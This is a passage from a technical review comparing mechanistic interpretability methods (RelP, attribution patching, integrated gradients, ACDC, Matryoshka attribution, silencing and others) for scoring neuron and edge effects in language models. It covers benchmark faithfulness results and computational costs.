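| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.68, 0.92 |
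| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.39, 0.77 |

RelP was more accurate than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. For feedforward outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's predictions had almost no relationship with the measured effects, while RelP's were nearly right. RelP's correlations were only between 0.55 and 0.62 in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, but a single model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

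RelP's advantage could be smaller for single neurons. Replacing a whole feedforward output changes the rest of the network a lot, and gradients predict the effects of large changes poorly. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was especially unreliable for the first feedforward block, which acts as an extension of the token embedding, so almost everything later depends on it. Replacing one neuron's activation is a much smaller change, and Kramár and colleagues expected gradients to work well for single neurons.

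RelP did better than integrated gradients for the neurons that match verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, and it also took less computation. Arora and colleagues needed one backward pass per example for RelP and ten for integrated gradients. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well for learned features, while RelP did somewhat better for neurons.

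Arora and colleagues also compared scores for edges between neurons of a language model, which few others have done. They started with up to 500,000 candidate edges per example and kept those with the largest scores. With about 100,000 edges, RelP restricted to direct effects preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb form. Integrated gradients and RelP with total effects both did worse.

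This is weaker evidence about edges than it seems. A neuron dropped out of the circuit once it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. According to the formula Arora and colleagues give, the test then replaced the missing neurons' activations with averages. The result therefore depends on which neurons stay connected, not on how they are connected.

### The benchmark, where exact effects can lose

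The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits as follows. Let m be the strength of the preference for the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component's activation taken from a second prompt. The benchmark computes f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and combines them in two ways. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of f, so it rewards components that favour the right answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is the best possible result. The distance is closer to what a dependency graph needs, because a graph should include inhibition as well as support.

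Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on this benchmark. For three combinations of model and task, they include circuits based on the exact effect of every edge, measured by intervening on one edge at a time. The table gives the performance ratios:

| Edge score | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
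|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients (IG-inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

On Qwen-2.5, integrated gradients chose better circuits than the exact effects did, although people use gradient methods to approximate those effects. This is because an exact effect measures what happens when one edge changes and everything else stays the same, whereas the benchmark changes most of the network at once. Integrated gradients use gradients at intermediate points where the whole input has partly changed, so they include some of what happens when many components change together. The score that best predicts single interventions is therefore not always the best one for choosing a circuit.

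The entry in the last row averages three gradient scores with the scores from a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Another successful entry removed edges whose scores changed sign across resamples of the training examples, and did especially well on the distance.

The rule for selecting edges can matter as much as the score. For GPT-2 on the names task, integrated gradients have a performance ratio of 1.85 but a distance of only 0.03. Different circuits must have produced these figures, because a curve that averages 1.85 is at least 0.85 away from 1 on average. Presumably the circuits for the first measure contain the edges with the highest signed scores, and those for the second contain the edges with the highest absolute scores.

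RelP does no better on the distance (lower is better) than edge attribution patching, the simplest gradient score. Arora and colleagues tested RelP with Llama 3.1 on five tasks, and it came first or second on each. Its average distance was 0.084, compared with 0.080 for edge attribution patching. Two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection averaged 0.74. These figures are for edges between attention heads and feedforward blocks, and Arora and colleagues reported only the best of several RelP variants.

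#### Results from 2026

Methods that learn scores by testing sets of components now lead on the performance ratio. Matryoshka attribution, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, beat the runner-up by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and benchmark task. But its circuits show a stronger preference than the full model does.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduced a competitor, JuntaLearner, that accounts for interactions between components. Subtracting each distance from 1 and adding up the results for twelve combinations of model and task gives JuntaLearner 9.1 out of a possible 12 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0. Matryoshka attribution is ahead on the performance ratio, mostly because of the overshoot, though its circuits also become faithful at smaller sizes. JuntaLearner did better than the exact effects of single components on a summary that rewards small faithful circuits. The comparison on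 distance may be unfair to Matryoshka attribution, because it used circuits that the method's developers had already released and had apparently not trained for a small distance.

Searching by intervention can also do much better than ranking edges by score. ACDC, as *CircuitKIT* describes it, removes edges one at a time and leaves each out only if the model's performance stays within a set tolerance. Each test runs on a network that already lacks the edges removed earlier, so it reveals when a second source has become indispensable because the first is gone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with edge scores from integrated gradients on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while integrated gradients kept 2% to 15% with circuits of the same size and needed 1.5 to 5 times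 as many edges to be comparably faithful. The overlap between the two methods' edges (Jaccard index) fell from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed et al., 2023) had reached the opposite conclusion. The outcome probably depends on the task and on whether the circuits being compared are the same size.

Like Matryoshka attribution, this kind of search can leave out one of two redundant sources, so a small circuit with high accuracy may not include everything the target depends on.

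### How far the rankings agree

The choice of score may matter less near the top of a ranking than these results suggest. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that match verbs to subjects in Pythia-1B. They used 400 pairs of sentences to rank the feedforward neurons with RelP and, as a check, with eight-step integrated gradients. The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit, which the researchers confirmed by intervention, were in the top 35 of both.

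Li and Subramani found much less agreement between the same two scores. Their neuron circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16, whereas sharing 44 of 50 neurons gives an overlap of 0.79. One difference is that they selected the top 10% of neurons for each example separately, so their circuits reached much further down the ranking and they did not average out noise across examples.

Yao and colleagues also ran RelP once with the routes through other feedforward blocks cut off and once with all routes open. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Changing the reference value from the paired sentence's activation to zero made less difference. It left the order of the top 50 unchanged and kept 944 of the top 1,024 neurons.

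The two sets of 1,024 neurons did almost equally well in the interventions, though they shared only about a third of their members. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of each set, along with those of the attention heads that carry the information, with averages. This removed 98% of the preference for the right verb with the direct-effect set and 95% with the total-effect set. Much of this reduction came from the attention heads and the few neurons at the top. A test on the output can therefore give nearly the same result for two quite different selections of neurons, so it can't show which selection belongs in the graph.

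Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that feedforward blocks cause most of the disagreement between rankings on the benchmark. The neurons in a neuron graph are inside these blocks, so rankings that agree well on attention heads may still disagree on neurons.

In the edge test on the last block of ResNet50, the cross-layer gradient score of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better than the silencing score of Kwon and colleagues, with steeper curves both for removing edges and for adding them. Kwon and colleagues point out that the gradient method builds one circuit tied to a class, while theirs builds many circuits for separate concepts in a picture. The test measures performance on the class, so it suits the first kind of circuit. Even so, these results don't suggest that measuring each effect directly ranks edges better than estimating it from a gradient.

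### What all the scores between two layers cost

Suppose we want a score for every pair of neurons in two layers of 3,072 neurons each, the width of a feedforward block in the smallest GPT-2. That makes about 9.4 million pairs. The table gives the number of passes at one token, for effects that go through other parts of the network on the way:

| Score | One input | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, or RelP | 3,072 backward passes | 3.07 million |
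| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 153,600 backward passes | 154 million |
| Silencing | 3,072 forward passes | 3.07 million |
| Shapley values, 1,000 random orders | 3.07 million forward passes | 3.07 billion |
| Squared weight times variance | one matrix product, plus activation statistics | 1,000 forward passes and the same matrix product |

Compute for the methods in the first two rows grows with the number of targets, because each backward pass starts from a single target. For the next two rows, it grows with the number of sources, because each rerun changes the sources and shows the effect on every target at once.

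Scoring all pairs of neurons between two layers of equal width takes the same amount of compute with gradients as with silencing, but the difference is large when only some of the pairs are needed. A single target in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 33,792 neurons in earlier layers. Scoring them takes one backward pass with gradients or 33,792 reruns with silencing. Scoring a single source in the first layer against all 33,792 neurons in later layers takes 33,792 backward passes or one rerun.

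Integrated gradients need 50 forward passes, which are shared by all targets, and 50 backward passes for each target. Some variants take longer. One in CircuitKIT takes about twice as long as ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of steps, but it can help where the straight path crosses a region with almost no gradient. Shapley values need about 3,072 runs for each random order, and each run can be used for all targets.

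Matryoshka attribution and knockoffs don't fit the table. Matryoshka attribution would take 15.4 million training steps, at 5,000 for each of the 3,072 targets. Knockoffs need no extra passes, but they require fitting a regression for each target. Each regression has 6,144 variables, one for every source and one for every knockoff. Repeating the procedure 50 times, as Vu and colleagues did to stabilise their results, would take 153,600 regressions.

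The variance score takes by far the least computation. It requires a matrix product of the input weights of 3,072 target neurons and the output vectors of 3,072 source neurons. Each vector has 768 numbers, so this takes about 7.2 billion multiplications. The attention and feedforward blocks of the smallest GPT-2 have about 85 million weights and use each one once per token, so the product takes roughly as much computation as running the model on 85 tokens. Using more inputs improves the statistics without making the matrix product larger.

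The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. On one A40 graphics processor, Yao and colleagues took about 40 seconds to score all of Pythia-1B's feedforward neurons at one token position with RelP. Integrated gradients took about two minutes, only three times as long despite using eight steps. Testing a selected circuit by intervention took one or two seconds.

#### Direct edges need only arithmetic

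Most of these differences disappear if the graph contains only direct effects. With the normalising divisor fixed, the matrix product gives the weights for all pairs of GPT-2 neurons at once. Computing the effect of silencing one source then takes a subtraction and one evaluation of the activation function, or 9.4 million evaluations for all pairs. Gradients and integrated gradients take about the same amount of work, because both have simple formulas in this case.

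Even Shapley values become practical for direct edges. For each of the 1,000 orders, the method adds the sources' contributions to a running total for every target. This takes 9.4 billion additions in total and as many evaluations of the activation function, which is about as much computation as the matrix product. A modern graphics processor can do it in seconds, so limited computing power is no reason to prefer an approximation for these edges.

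#### Screening first, then testing

When effects pass through several layers, researchers often rank edges with a fast attribution score and then confirm the highest-ranked ones by intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, describes this procedure.

How much screening saves depends on the number of targets. For one target with 3,072 sources, a backward pass followed by interventions on the 16 best sources takes 17 passes instead of 3,072 reruns. For ten targets, it takes at most 170. For all 3,072 targets, screening would save almost nothing, because the selected edges would probably involve most of the sources. Testing them would take nearly as many reruns as silencing every source, which would give the exact effects on all the targets.

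It also can't recover a source that the first score missed, such as *a* or *b* when gradient times activation gives both a score of 0 for *t*.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared all five families on the same hidden neurons. Cao and colleagues left out silencing, the variance score and sampled Shapley values, and worked with image classifiers from 2014 and 2015. Knittel and Pfister predicted the activations of hidden neurons in language models, but compared their score only with its own two factors and with random selection. The other comparisons in language models measure the effect on the output.

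A suitable test would compute every score for hidden neurons in a recent language model on one set of inputs. On a second set, researchers would silence single sources, the highest-scoring groups of sources and random groups, and measure the change in each target's activation. The inputs must differ because a silencing score is defined as the effect of silencing one source, so it would predict that effect perfectly on the same input. Its accuracy on new inputs would show how well an exact measurement carries over, which is a useful standard for judging the other scores.

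Every score would have to use the same reference value as the intervention, and the test should be repeated with zero, averages and counterfactual inputs to see whether the ranking of the scores changes. The results should also include the size of the errors, since a score that doubles every effect still correlates perfectly with the real effects. For direct edges, this takes only recorded activations and arithmetic. The variance score would be especially interesting to test because it takes little computation but ignores the activation function and the correlations between sources.
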